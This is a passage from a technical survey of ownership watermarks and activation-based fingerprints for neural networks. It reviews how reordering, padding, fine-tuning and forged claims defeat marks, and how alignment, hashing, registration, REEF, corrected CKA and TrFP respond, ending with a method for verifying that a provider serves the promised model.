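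Before the change, every test separated them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. For DeepSigns, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.85 when the change affected one of the two marked layers, and to between 0.40 and 0.54, about the same as guessing, when it affected both. The change took 2 to 103 seconds, depending on the network, and none of the networks performed any worse. The version of DeepSigns in this test uses the responses to 100 unusual inputs instead of class averages, but it depends on neuron order in the same way.

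MTLSign, one of the five tests, reads the mark from activations with a small trained neural network, but it did no better than a fixed matrix, and its AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.55. DICTION's projection network also takes activations in a fixed order, so reordering them should disrupt it too, unless the owner first restores the order.

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested nine published white-box watermarks against padding, which adds idle neurons to a marked model. Five of the watermarks were in weights, two were in activations, and two relied on passports, secret inputs that the network needs in order to perform well. Yan and colleagues reproduced each method with its designers' settings, then added idle neurons disguised as ordinary ones. Most of the methods could no longer run because the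 marked layer had the wrong width. To get a reading, Yan and colleagues discarded the neurons with the smallest weights until the width was right.

The share of wrong bits in the DeepSigns watermark rose from zero to 47.59%, while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 89.94%. The other activation watermark, in an image-captioning model, reached 56.95% wrong bits with no loss of caption quality. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% idle neurons was enough to defeat a watermark.

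Part of the error rate comes from the crude rule for discarding neurons, which may have removed real ones and kept idle ones. Anyone who knows the original architecture can also see that padding has enlarged the layer. The experiment is strong evidence that the standard procedures fail, but the marked neurons are still in the network, so an owner might be able to find them again.

### Putting the neurons back in order

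Two neurons that do the same job respond to the same inputs in the same pattern, wherever they appear in the model file. An owner can therefore match the neurons in a suspect model with those in the original, restore their order and scale, and read the watermark as usual. Researchers call this neuron alignment.

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, gave each neuron a code of 160 binary digits, one for each specially designed input. Each digit records whether the neuron's response to that input is close to 0 or close to 2.5. They tested four watermarks, not including DeepSigns. Reordering the neurons reduced the verification success rate to zero, and alignment restored it to between 95% and 99% on the ResNet-18 network. When they also fine-tuned the model, which blurs the codes, alignment restored the rate to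 only 75% to 90%. With pruning, it restored the rate to 74% to 84%.

NeuronMap, the method that Li, Wang and Liew proposed in 2023, compares the full responses instead of rounding them to two levels. Let Y[j] be the list of responses of the owner's neuron j to a set of inputs, and Y′[i] the responses of the suspect's neuron i to the same inputs. For each i, the method looks for the j and the scaling factor β that minimize

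‖Y′[i] − β · Y[j]‖²

Suppose the owner's three neurons respond to three inputs with (0.4, 0, 1.2), (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) and (2.1, 0.5, 0), and the suspect's first neuron responds to the same inputs with (4.2, 1.0, 0). This is twice the third list, so the suspect's first neuron is the owner's third neuron scaled by 2.

NeuronMap restored the AUC to 1.00 for all five tests on all six networks, using as few as ten inputs. Random noise worked well as input, while specially designed inputs did worst because fine-tuning disturbed the extreme responses they produced. When Li, Wang and Liew combined reordering and rescaling with fine-tuning or pruning, the AUC for DeepSigns after alignment was between 0.96 and 1.00, almost the same as without the reordering. Alignment therefore undoes reordering and rescaling, but not the damage from fine-tuning or pruning.

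An investigator has to match the neurons without looking at the watermark, because there are so many possible orders that someone who searched for the one that gave the best reading could probably extract any 128-bit string from almost any network. NeuronMap avoids this by using only the neurons' responses. Li, Wang and Liew also found a limit in one layer of an image-compressing network. After pruning more than 60% of the weights, they could no longer tell from the aligned weights whether the layer came from the owner's network or an independent one. This matters little for ordinary classifiers, since pruning that much lowered the accuracy of two of them by 55 and 87 percentage points.

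Padding a network with idle neurons is harder to undo. Yan and colleagues removed these neurons by merging those whose incoming weights were proportional and deleting those that contributed nothing. All nine watermarks remained unreadable because the weights were still not at their original scale. They concluded that the owner needs the original model for comparison.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, report a full recovery. Their method, CANON, finds redundant neurons by their responses to test inputs, removes them, and corrects every later layer that used them. The main difficulty in modern architectures is that these corrections must agree wherever branches of the network meet. The team tested the same nine watermarks on four convolutional networks, all trained on MNIST digits. Five kinds of padding, combined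 with reordering and rescaling, left 43% to 61% of the DeepSigns bits correct. After CANON, all the bits were correct in every network and under every kind of padding, and a recovery usually took less than a minute.

That result depends on a final step that matches the recovered weights with a clean copy of the original model. Jiang and colleagues say that CANON does not require the original, but this is true only of removing the idle neurons. Without the clean copy, they read between 45% and 56% of the DeepSigns bits correctly, which is no better than chance. An owner will normally have the original, but must be willing to show it to whoever judges the dispute.

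CANON does not work across the attention layers of language models. Transformers also allow broader changes, such as the rotation of the hidden state by quantization methods like QuaRot, which leaves the original features without individual counterparts to match. Instead of pairing neurons, an owner would have to estimate the whole rotation from the two models' responses, which should be possible with enough inputs.

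Alignment also works in spiking neural networks, whose neurons send brief pulses. In *MeMark* (2026), reordering the neurons changed the outputs by at most 0.0000029 but made the owner's key point to the wrong neurons. Matching neurons by their responses made it possible to update the key without changing the model. Rescaling changes the outputs of these networks considerably unless the level at which a neuron fires is scaled as well.

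Once an owner has matched hundreds of neurons in this way, the match is strong evidence of copying, even before anyone reads a watermark. The watermark then only connects the model with a particular owner. Some similarity scores don't require this matching because reordering the neurons doesn't change them.

### Independent tests of retraining, pruning and overwriting

The 2021 study by Lukas and colleagues was the first broad test of watermarks by researchers who had not designed them. They counted a watermark as removed if its detection score fell below the threshold while the model lost no more than five points of accuracy. None of the eleven methods they tested survived every attack. DeepSigns withstood two retraining attacks designed to remove watermarks from a model's outputs, but failed against a third that altered the filter weights before retraining.

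It also failed when the attacker used the marked model's answers to train a different network. The new network learns to give similar outputs, but nothing in its training encourages it to produce the same hidden activations, so no watermark carries over and there are no matching neurons to align. At the cloud prices of the time, training a standard ImageNet classifier cost about $43 from scratch, or about $10 by adapting a publicly available network. The same approach would cost far more for a large language model.

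Later tests of ordinary fine-tuning and pruning were mostly more favourable. The table compares the original DeepSigns results with those of other teams. Li, Wang and Liew report AUC, and Bellafqira and Coatrieux report wrong bits in 256-bit marks.

| Change to the model | Rouhani and colleagues | Later tests of DeepSigns |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | no wrong bits after 200 epochs | Bellafqira and Coatrieux: after 100 epochs, 34% to 55% wrong in the preprint and 2% to 33% in the journal version; Li, Wang and Liew: AUC 0.98 to 1.00 |
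| Pruning, then retraining | no wrong bits with up to 80–99% of weights removed | Li, Wang and Liew: AUC 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Overwriting | no wrong bits | Bellafqira and Coatrieux: 9% to 48% wrong in the preprint, 20% to 48% in the journal version |
| Reordering | not among their tests | Lukas and colleagues: mark removed |
| Training another model on the answers | not among their tests | Lukas and colleagues: mark removed |

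The journal results for fine-tuning are compatible with those of Li, Wang and Liew. In their tests, fine-tuning raised the error score for DeepSigns by between 0.003 and 0.14, so some of the mark was lost, but the marked models still scored much better than independent ones. Long marks did not survive fine-tuning unharmed, but an owner can usually still detect the mark. The exceptions are the fully connected network and LeNet in the preprint, which lost the mark entirely.

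The claim that a thief would ruin the model is less well supported. Li, Wang and Liew also pruned and retrained networks until all five ownership tests had an AUC below 0.6, and the four classifiers lost between 1.7 and 3.6 points of accuracy. Many thieves would accept that loss, although the attack took up to 48 minutes of computing and reordering avoids both. Random pruning without retraining reduced the same networks' accuracy by 11 to 55 points.

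### When a rival produces a second mark

A rival may be able to dispute ownership of a model without removing the owner's watermark. If the rival can show another mark in the same model, a judge has to decide between two claimants who each have a matching key.

Sometimes the rival trains a second mark into the copy. Large models often have room for both. In *EmbTracker* (2026), a watermark for language models that several parties train together, both marks could be read after a rival added one by the same method. The rival may also find a mark without changing the model, as is possible with FreeMark. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) describes the same weakness in watermarks written into weights, where a forger keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the key until it gives the desired string.

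DeepSigns is at least as vulnerable to false claims, because its bits depend only on the signs of the projections. If a column of the projection matrix gives the wrong bit, multiplying that column by −1 corrects it. A claimant can therefore alter any random matrix to extract any chosen string from any model. Since the normal distribution is symmetrical, the altered matrix looks as random as the original, so a perfect match is no evidence of ownership unless the claimant fixed the matrix without using the finished model.

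### Hashed marks

Yao and colleagues close this loophole by calculating the string from the key. They use a hash function, whose output changes completely after even a small change to the data. If K is the secret matrix, the string is

b = H(K)

A forger who changes one column of K to correct a bit also changes the whole string, so the correction is useless. The owner can add a name or other identifier to the hashed data, which ties the string to a person or company.

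In their method, called NeuralMark, the string also determines which weights carry the mark. The owner lines up the repeated string with the list of weights, keeps the weights next to a 1, and may repeat this on the weights kept. Suppose there are 16 weights, the owner's string is 1010 and the rival's is 0110. After one round each has eight weights, and they share four. After two rounds each has four, and they share none. A rival who writes a strong second mark will then mostly alter weights that the owner's mark doesn't use. Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark on 13 architectures, including transformers.

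NeuralMark works on weights, but an owner could likewise calculate a DeepSigns string by hashing the projection matrix. Hashing prevents a rival from fitting the key, but not from trying many keys. Trying keys is hopeless if the judge requires an exact 256-bit match. However, a preprint by Bellafqira and Coatrieux reports 36% wrong bits for ResNet18 after 150 epochs of fine-tuning. If the judge accepts errors up to that rate, roughly one random key in 240,000 would pass, and a computer could find one quickly. A threshold that rules out coincidence may therefore still let a forger succeed. A limit of 21% wrong bits would be safe, because random keys almost never come that close.

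Other methods make the model's performance depend on the key. *CHIP* (2025) uses hashed passports, and forged passports reduced accuracy by 13.68 points on average. This drop exposed some false claims, and checks on the hash and the signature rejected others.

### Dated registration

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that dates settle most disputes over second watermarks. Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to their identity, the model, and the secret inputs with their expected answers. This commitment is a short code that hides the data behind it but prevents anyone from changing that data later. A forger needs the finished model to make inputs and answers that match it, so they can only commit to them after the owner has. The judge checks that both the owner's model and the suspect model pass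 the test on the owner's secret inputs, that the owner's commitment is valid, and that it is older than any the suspect has made.

*EmbTracker* proposes a similar rule, in which each party includes a timestamp in its signed message and registers the message with a trusted authority, and the earliest registration wins. Neither proposal can help an owner who registers late, because a rival with a leaked copy of the model could register first.

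Without a registry, a judge can ask each side for evidence that only the real owner should have. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests asking for the unmarked original and a copy that carries a single mark. A rival might subtract their own mark from the stolen model and present the result as the original, but it would still contain the owner's mark. This test is useful only if the owner's watermark is hard to remove. It can't settle a dispute over FreeMark because FreeMark never changes the model, so the marked and unmarked versions are the same.

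*DeepTracer* (2025) tested an attack in which a rival trains a copy on the original model's answers. The rival used 20% of the training samples to add a second mark and the rest to copy the model. In the copies, the owner's mark succeeded on 95% to 100% of the secret inputs, while the rival's succeeded on 11.16%, 9.79% and 0.89%, close to chance for tasks with 10, 10 and 100 classes. DeepTracer uses outputs instead of activations, so the result may not apply to marks in hidden layers.

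### Claims against models that nobody copied

Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined 16 ownership methods that use a model's outputs, and showed how a dishonest accuser could register false evidence before the accused model exists. Dating the evidence therefore does not protect an innocent developer whose model is newer. The accuser exploits adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. Separately trained classifiers often misclassify the same altered image, so a set of such images can look like a secret mark in all of them. In their experiments, false claims succeeded against all the methods they tested, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service.

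If the judge sets the threshold just above the highest score among a few independent models, an honest developer's model may exceed it by accident. If the threshold is as high as the lowest score among known copies, false claims are harder, but a thief can more easily alter a copy to fall below it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider an average of the two groups' scores most sensible in practice, and insist that the judge set the threshold before seeing any claim.

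Fingerprints can also be falsely claimed. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested three fingerprinting methods and found that after a false claim, independently trained models could appear at least as close to the accuser's model as real copies did.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not study white-box watermarks. Activation marks with a fixed random matrix should be harder to claim falsely, because separately trained networks have their neurons in different orders and an accuser can't predict the activations of a model that doesn't exist yet. If the key has adjustable parts, as in FreeMark and DICTION, an accuser could register one that matches almost any network. Its early date would be valid, so a judge would also have to try the key on unrelated networks.

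## Recognising a copied model from its unaltered activations

Fingerprints have no secret key, so they can identify a copy only if activations are specific to one model. Researchers test this by comparing a model's activations with those of its copies and of separately trained models on the same inputs.

### Comparing neuron by neuron

In *Copy, Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues base DeepJudge, an early method for classifiers, on the assumption that each neuron's outputs follow their own statistical distribution, which should differ between models. They compare each neuron in the original with the neuron in the same position in the suspect, input by input, without fitting any distributions. One measure is the average gap between the two outputs. Another is the share of inputs on which only one of the two neurons is active, meaning its output is above a set level. Two further measures apply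 the same ideas to whole layers.

For each neuron, DeepJudge adjusts an ordinary input until the neuron's output passes roughly the highest value it reached on the training data. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for each measure using independent networks, which they trained with the same architecture but from a different random start or on different data. A suspect counts as a copy if most of the measures fall below their thresholds. On three image datasets and one of spoken commands, all four activation measures perfectly separated fine-tuned and pruned copies from independent networks, even after 60% of the weights were pruned.

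*Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents NFARD, a method that needs only ordinary images. It records a neuron's outputs on 1,000 images as a vector, then measures the distance and angle between that vector and the one from the neuron in the same position in the suspect model. To judge whether the suspect is unusually close to the original, it uses five reference networks for comparison, which have the original's architecture and training data but different random initial weights.

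Luan and colleagues tested NFARD on a collection of 250 image classifiers. With access to a layer about a quarter of the way into each network, NFARD recognised all 96 copies that kept the original's architecture and task, and wrongly flagged none of 60 independent networks. The average cosine distance, which is 0 for lists that point the same way and 1 for lists at right angles, was 0.07 or less for each type of copy and 0.96 for the independent networks. The results depend on good reference networks. On another collection, where the reference networks were much less accurate than the originals (55% against 80% in one example), every method tested produced more false positives.

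These results are good evidence that separately trained classifiers have different activations at the same positions. But part of the difference comes from the arbitrary order of the neurons. A thief could therefore make a copied model look separately trained by reordering its neurons, unless the owner restores the order before comparing activations.

For copies with a different architecture, NFARD fits the linear map that best converts one network's activations into the other's. Such a map would undo a reordering, but it is also very flexible. The distilled copies in the collection came from ResNet-50, whose second-to-last layer has 2,048 features. With only 1,000 images, a map from 2,048 features can usually reproduce any list of 1,000 values exactly, whichever network produced them. The near-zero distances reported for these copies are therefore weak evidence of copying. The main results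 combine all 60 independent networks in one row, so they do not show whether an unrelated small network would also score near zero.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, first compared language models in another way. They trained a small classifier on the activations of Llama-2-7B at layer 18 to tell whether the model was reading a question followed by a true or a false answer. The classifier was right 80% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 74% to 76% on the activations of four fine-tuned versions. On Mistral, Baichuan, Qwen and InternLM it was right 45% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

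Reordering the features defeats this test too. The classifier also can't process activations from a pruned copy with fewer features. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 features per token, but its pruned version, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, has 2,048.

### REEF and centered kernel alignment

REEF, a method by Zhang and colleagues, measures how similar the activations for different inputs are within each model, then compares these similarities between models using centered kernel alignment (CKA). If a model's activations are similar for prompts 1 and 2 but different for prompt 3, the same is probably true of a copy, even if its features differ in order or number. REEF uses the activations at layer 18 for 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

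Let X be a table of the suspect's activations, with one row per prompt and one column per feature, and Y the same table for the original. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract each feature's average over the prompts, which is the centering.
2. Multiply each pair of rows, feature by feature, and add up the products. For X this gives K = XXᵀ, a table of 200 by 200 numbers that measures how similarly the model treats each pair of prompts. For Y it gives L = YYᵀ.
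3. Compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The paper's formula looks different but gives the same result, the cosine of the angle between K and L, with each treated as one long list. For these tables, the cosine runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model has two features, and its centered activations for three prompts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The matrix K contains the dot products between these activations. Its diagonal is 1, 1 and 2, the entry for prompts 1 and 2 is 0, and the entries pairing either of them with prompt 3 are −1. A second model has one feature, with values 1, −1 and 0 for the same prompts. Its matrix L has a diagonal of 1, 1 and 0, an entry of −1 for prompts 1 and 2, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matching entries of K and L and adding the results gives 2. The squared entries sum to 10 for K and 4 for L, so CKA is 2/√(10 × 4), or about 0.32.

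If someone swaps the two features of the first model, its activations become (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1), and every entry of K stays the same, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. In matrix notation, reordering multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, and

(XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because PPᵀ is the identity matrix. The same is true of any rotation, so CKA also ignores the rotations that some quantization methods apply. Multiplying all features by one constant makes no difference either. Zhang and colleagues describe this as invariance to column-wise scaling, but their proof covers only one constant for the whole table. Scaling each feature by a different amount does change the score.

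### What REEF reported

Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with models derived from it and with unrelated ones such as Mistral-7B, Baichuan-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. The average similarity was 0.96 for the derived models and 0.24 for the unrelated ones. At layer 18 alone, the figures were 0.997 and 0.22. Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama-2-7B on up to 700 billion more tokens, still scored 0.996. Pruned versions scored at least 0.93. OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber, which have the Llama architecture but were trained on other data, had low similarity to Llama-2-7B.

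On these figures, activations are both stable and specific, but some of the paper's other results fit this conclusion poorly. FuseLLM-7B learned from the outputs of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-2-7B and MPT-7B. It scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA-2 and 0.62 with MPT, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as correct identifications. But CKA is the cosine of an angle, so a score of 0.9996 means that the tables of FuseLLM and Llama-2-7B are less than 2 degrees apart and must make almost the same angle with any third table. If all the models were processed the same way, Llama-2-7B itself would score between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA-2 and between 0.60 and 0.64 with MPT, although it is unrelated to both.

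The scores for a second fused model, FuseChat-7B, are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the scores of three pruned models in the same table (0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991).

The gap between the scores of derived and unrelated models also depended on the prompts. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements, many of them hostile, about social groups. The scores of unrelated models fell steadily as Zhang and colleagues added prompts, then settled below 0.2. They took this to mean that very different models need more samples, but a bias in CKA is a simpler explanation.

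### High scores from random numbers

Tang and colleagues demonstrated the bias in October 2026 by computing CKA between two tables of independent random numbers. With 200 rows and 8,192 columns, CKA was 0.976.

The cause is the diagonal of K, where each row is multiplied by itself. For a row of d standard normal numbers, this product is a sum of d squares and comes to about d, here 8,192. The product of two different rows is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, and its typical size is √d, here about 90. Any such table therefore has a strong diagonal and little else, and two tables with strong diagonals look alike. Adding up the typical sizes for n rows gives

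CKA ≈ d / (d + n)

which is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. With 4,096 features and 200 prompts it would be 0.95. To push the score of two random tables of 8,192 columns below 0.1, an investigator would need more than 73,000 prompts.

The correction is to leave out the diagonals. If K̃ and L̃ are the tables made from uncentered activations, with their diagonals set to zero, and s(·) is the sum of all entries of a table, the unbiased version of the comparison is

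[s(K̃∘L̃) + s(K̃)s(L̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2s(K̃L̃)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where K̃∘L̃ multiplies matching entries and K̃L̃ is the ordinary matrix product. The second and third terms do the centering. The same expression, applied to K̃ with itself and to L̃ with itself, replaces the two sums under the square root. With this correction, the score of the random tables fell from 0.976 to 0.001.

The bias affects real activations less than random numbers, because real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions and so behave as if they had far fewer features. The correction therefore makes less difference for real models.

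### Unrelated models that look alike

Tang and colleagues then applied the corrected measure to seven pretrained language models, none derived from another: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. Using last-token activations from 200 TruthfulQA prompts, they found similarities between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.77.

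To see how much of this similarity came from the architecture, they replaced all the weights with random ones. Most pairs of untrained models scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and the average was 0.46. Some similarity therefore exists before training, perhaps because all the models receive the same prompts and some prompts share words. Training on similar text for similar tasks adds more, because models that represent the same sentences well tend to agree about which sentences are alike, and CKA measures this agreement.

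Tang and colleagues also ran REEF on the seven models and their instruction-tuned versions. Without the bias correction, similarity averaged 0.84 for related pairs and 0.72 for unrelated ones, and the two groups overlapped. With the correction, the averages were 0.80 and 0.65. The base model Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674), so no threshold can classify both pairs correctly.

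In a larger test, all 672 pairs of unrelated models scored above 0.5 with REEF. Tang and colleagues used 0.5 as the threshold for all methods, so REEF would have wrongly identified a copy in every pair. They took the threshold from earlier work, including the REEF paper, where 0.5 is only the border between two color bands in a table of results. The test therefore shows that 0.5 is a bad threshold for REEF, but not whether activations could work with a better one.

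### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Zeng, Chen and Wu (September 2026) report a more favourable result in their benchmark paper, *Beyond QA Matching*. They collected 34 language models, 22 of which had a documented parent, meaning the model that their developers started from. For each of the 22, REEF ranked up to 19 candidate parents. Its AUC was 0.97 for distinguishing true parents from candidates in other model families, and 0.95 for distinguishing them from all wrong candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 of the 22 cases and among the top three in 21.

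A high AUC is compatible with the failure at 0.5 because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if three derived models score 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95 and three unrelated ones score 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78, the AUC is 1 because every derived model scores higher than every unrelated one. A threshold of 0.5 would still label all six as copies, while a threshold of 0.8 would classify them correctly. DeepJudge and NFARD avoid this problem by setting their thresholds from the scores of independently trained networks.

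A good ranking is still of limited use in an ownership dispute, because one candidate always comes first, even if the suspect's real parent is not on the list or the developer trained the suspect from scratch. Ranking helps to find the most likely source of a known copy, but clearing an innocent developer requires a threshold. The seven cases where REEF did not identify the parent matter less, since some of the wrong candidates were close relatives of the parent, such as other models derived from the same base.

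Both critical papers present rival methods and share an author, Hanzhou Wu, so they are not fully independent checks. Zeng and colleagues' method compares how the probabilities of four answer options change after small edits to a question, without using activations, and it ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases.

### A difference in preprocessing

The studies may also have calculated REEF differently. Zeng and colleagues center each feature and then divide it by its standard deviation, which they call the validated convention for REEF. Neither the formulas in the REEF paper nor those of Tang and colleagues include this step.

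Dividing each feature by its standard deviation could change the scores a lot. Without this step, a feature whose values vary 50 times as much as another's has 2,500 times the weight in K, so a few features with a wide spread, such as those that carry massive activations, can determine the result. If those features track something simple that all models represent, such as prompt length, unrelated models will score high. Standardizing gives every feature the same weight. That could lower the similarity of unrelated models, but it could also raise it, because spreading the weight over thousands of features strengthens the bias from the diagonal. Standardized scores would also be unaffected by rescaling each feature separately, but unlike the unstandardized ones, they could change under rotations.

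The two teams appear not to have run the same calculation. For Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B compared with Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues report 0.97 and Tang and colleagues 0.57. The teams chose different unrelated models, which may explain some of the gap between the averages of 0.24 and 0.73, but both tested this pruned model. Running both versions on the same pairs would show how much depends on the standardization, but none of the three papers reports such a comparison. Until one is available, an investigator should distrust any fixed threshold for REEF, including one taken from the original figures.

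### TrFP: how the hidden state changes from layer to layer

Tang and colleagues argue that two models can arrive at similar activations by different routes. Their own method, TrFP, therefore measures how much each layer changes the hidden state. For each prompt it takes the last token and records its hidden state h₀ before the first layer, h₁ after the first layer, and so on. It then calculates three numbers for each layer:

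- The relative update, ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖, is the size of the layer's change compared with the hidden state it received.
- The change in relative update, δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁, indicates whether this layer does more or less than the one before. It is zero for the first layer.
- The accumulated change, eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖, is the distance from the starting point.

Suppose a hidden state with two features starts at (3, 4), moves to (6, 8) and then to (6, 2). The first layer adds (3, 4), which has length 5, to a state of length 5, so ρ is 1 and e is 5. The second layer adds (0, −6) to a state of length 10, so ρ is 0.6 and δ is −0.4. The distance from the start falls to 3.6 because the second layer undid part of the first layer's change.

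All three numbers depend only on lengths, which stay the same when someone reorders or rotates the features. They can also be compared between models whose hidden states have different widths.

The next step probably contributes most to specificity. At each layer, TrFP subtracts the average of each number over all the prompts and divides by its overall spread in that model. This removes whatever the layer does to every prompt, which may be similar in many models, and leaves the differences in how it treats each prompt. To compare two models, TrFP calculates the cosine between their three numbers for each prompt and layer, then averages the results. If one model has more layers, TrFP uses an evenly spaced selection of them. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated patterns should average close to zero.

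### Results on 56 models

Tang and colleagues built a collection of 56 models from the seven families, with base, instruction-tuned, fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. They compared 14 source models with the whole collection, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. They used a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

Two of the methods in the table use weights. PCS calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' weights, and it could not handle the seven quantized models. ICS calculates the cosine similarity between combinations of weights that don't depend on the order of the neurons. The other methods use internal responses. CREF measures responses along directions that represent concepts, and AttnDiff measures how the distribution of attention shifts between two conflicting prompts.

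| Method | Uses | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | weights | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | activations | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | activations | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | attention | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
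| TrFP | activations | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

TrFP was the only method that made no errors. This result comes from its designers, and nobody else has yet reported repeating it, but the test included some fairly hard cases. For example, TrFP distinguished Qwen2.5-7B from Qwen2.5-14B, although both come from the same developer and the corrected CKA between them was 0.80.

The collection lacks the hardest case: two language models that one team trained with the same architecture and data but from different random starts. Luan and colleagues ran that test for image classifiers, where it takes little compute. For language models, it would show whether TrFP identifies a particular training run or only the data and methods behind it. The difference may not matter in a dispute between two companies with different data, but it would if a former employee rebuilt a model with the same data and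 methods, because the new model would be unrelated in the sense used here.

The weight-based methods are the most specific. Their average score for unrelated pairs is almost zero, compared with 0.25 for TrFP. Their errors are missed copies, and the next table suggests that the 0.5 threshold caused some of these. Its rows for specific models give each model's similarity to the model it came from.

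| Model or pair | PCS | ICS | REEF | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-7B (500 billion more tokens) | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Llemma-7B (700 billion more tokens) | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B (pruned, then trained further) | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.573 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with all its neurons reordered | 0.043 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Average unrelated pair | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.728 | 0.248 |

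PCS missed the pruned and reordered models, and ICS missed the two heavily fine-tuned ones. But in every row, at least one of the two scores stayed far above its average for unrelated models. An owner who used both, with thresholds based on unrelated models, could have recognised all four. REEF gave the pruned model a lower score than the average unrelated pair.

A thief could defeat both weight-based methods by fine-tuning the copy extensively, which would defeat ICS, and then reordering its neurons, which would defeat PCS. TrFP should still recognise the copy, since it handled each change separately with little loss. This is the strongest argument for using activations when an investigator already has the weights.

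Comparing weights may also be more robust than REEF's original comparison suggested. Zhang and colleagues report a PCS of 0.025 for WizardMath-7B, a lightly fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, and conclude that weight comparison fails early. Tang and colleagues report 0.9996 for the same model. The difference is probably because Zhang and colleagues joined all the weights into one list, where adding even one token to a model's vocabulary would misalign most of the entries, while Tang and colleagues first matched the corresponding parts.

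### Trying to evade TrFP

TrFP's average score was 0.9996 after fine-tuning, 0.91 after pruning, 0.88 after quantization and 0.81 for merged models. Tang and colleagues also tried to evade TrFP by fine-tuning Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with an extra penalty for resembling the original. They assumed that the thief knows the method but not the owner's prompts. The similarity quickly fell toward −1 on the thief's own prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's, and stronger penalties mostly damaged the models.

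The prompts must therefore stay secret, because a thief who has them can train the model to fail the test on them. Tang and colleagues tested this attack on only two models, with 1,000 training steps, and leave stronger attacks to future work. New prompts are easy to choose, though, because 100 to 200 are enough for a steady score, and TrFP separated related from unrelated models with each of five prompt collections.

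### Checking that a provider runs the promised model

Activations can also help customers check that a provider is running the model it claims to run. Many companies offer open-weight models as a service, and a provider could save money by quietly running a more heavily quantized version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to check for this, one using activations and the other using only the generated text.

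Rerunning the model and looking for identical output does not work, because computers round the results of additions. The total therefore depends slightly on the order of the operations, which varies with the hardware and with what else the server is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs. The check has to distinguish this harmless variation from a real change to the model.

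Activation-DiFR, the version that uses activations, works in five steps:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed and use it to generate the same projection matrix P, which has D columns for the D features and only k rows, for example 8.
2. While generating text, the provider multiplies the activations a for a token by the matrix and sends the k resulting numbers, f = Pa, along with the text.
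3. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates f̂ = Pâ from its own activations â.
4. The distance ‖f − f̂‖ is the score for that token. The verifier averages it over several tokens, after capping extreme values.
5. The verifier compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs, including runs on different hardware.

The random matrix that multiplies the activations here only compresses the data, unlike the one in DeepSigns, which serves as a secret key. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a random projection to far fewer dimensions roughly preserves distances, so a few numbers can replace thousands.

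Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens. It needed more tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose results vary more between types of hardware, this took as many as 16 to 20 tokens.

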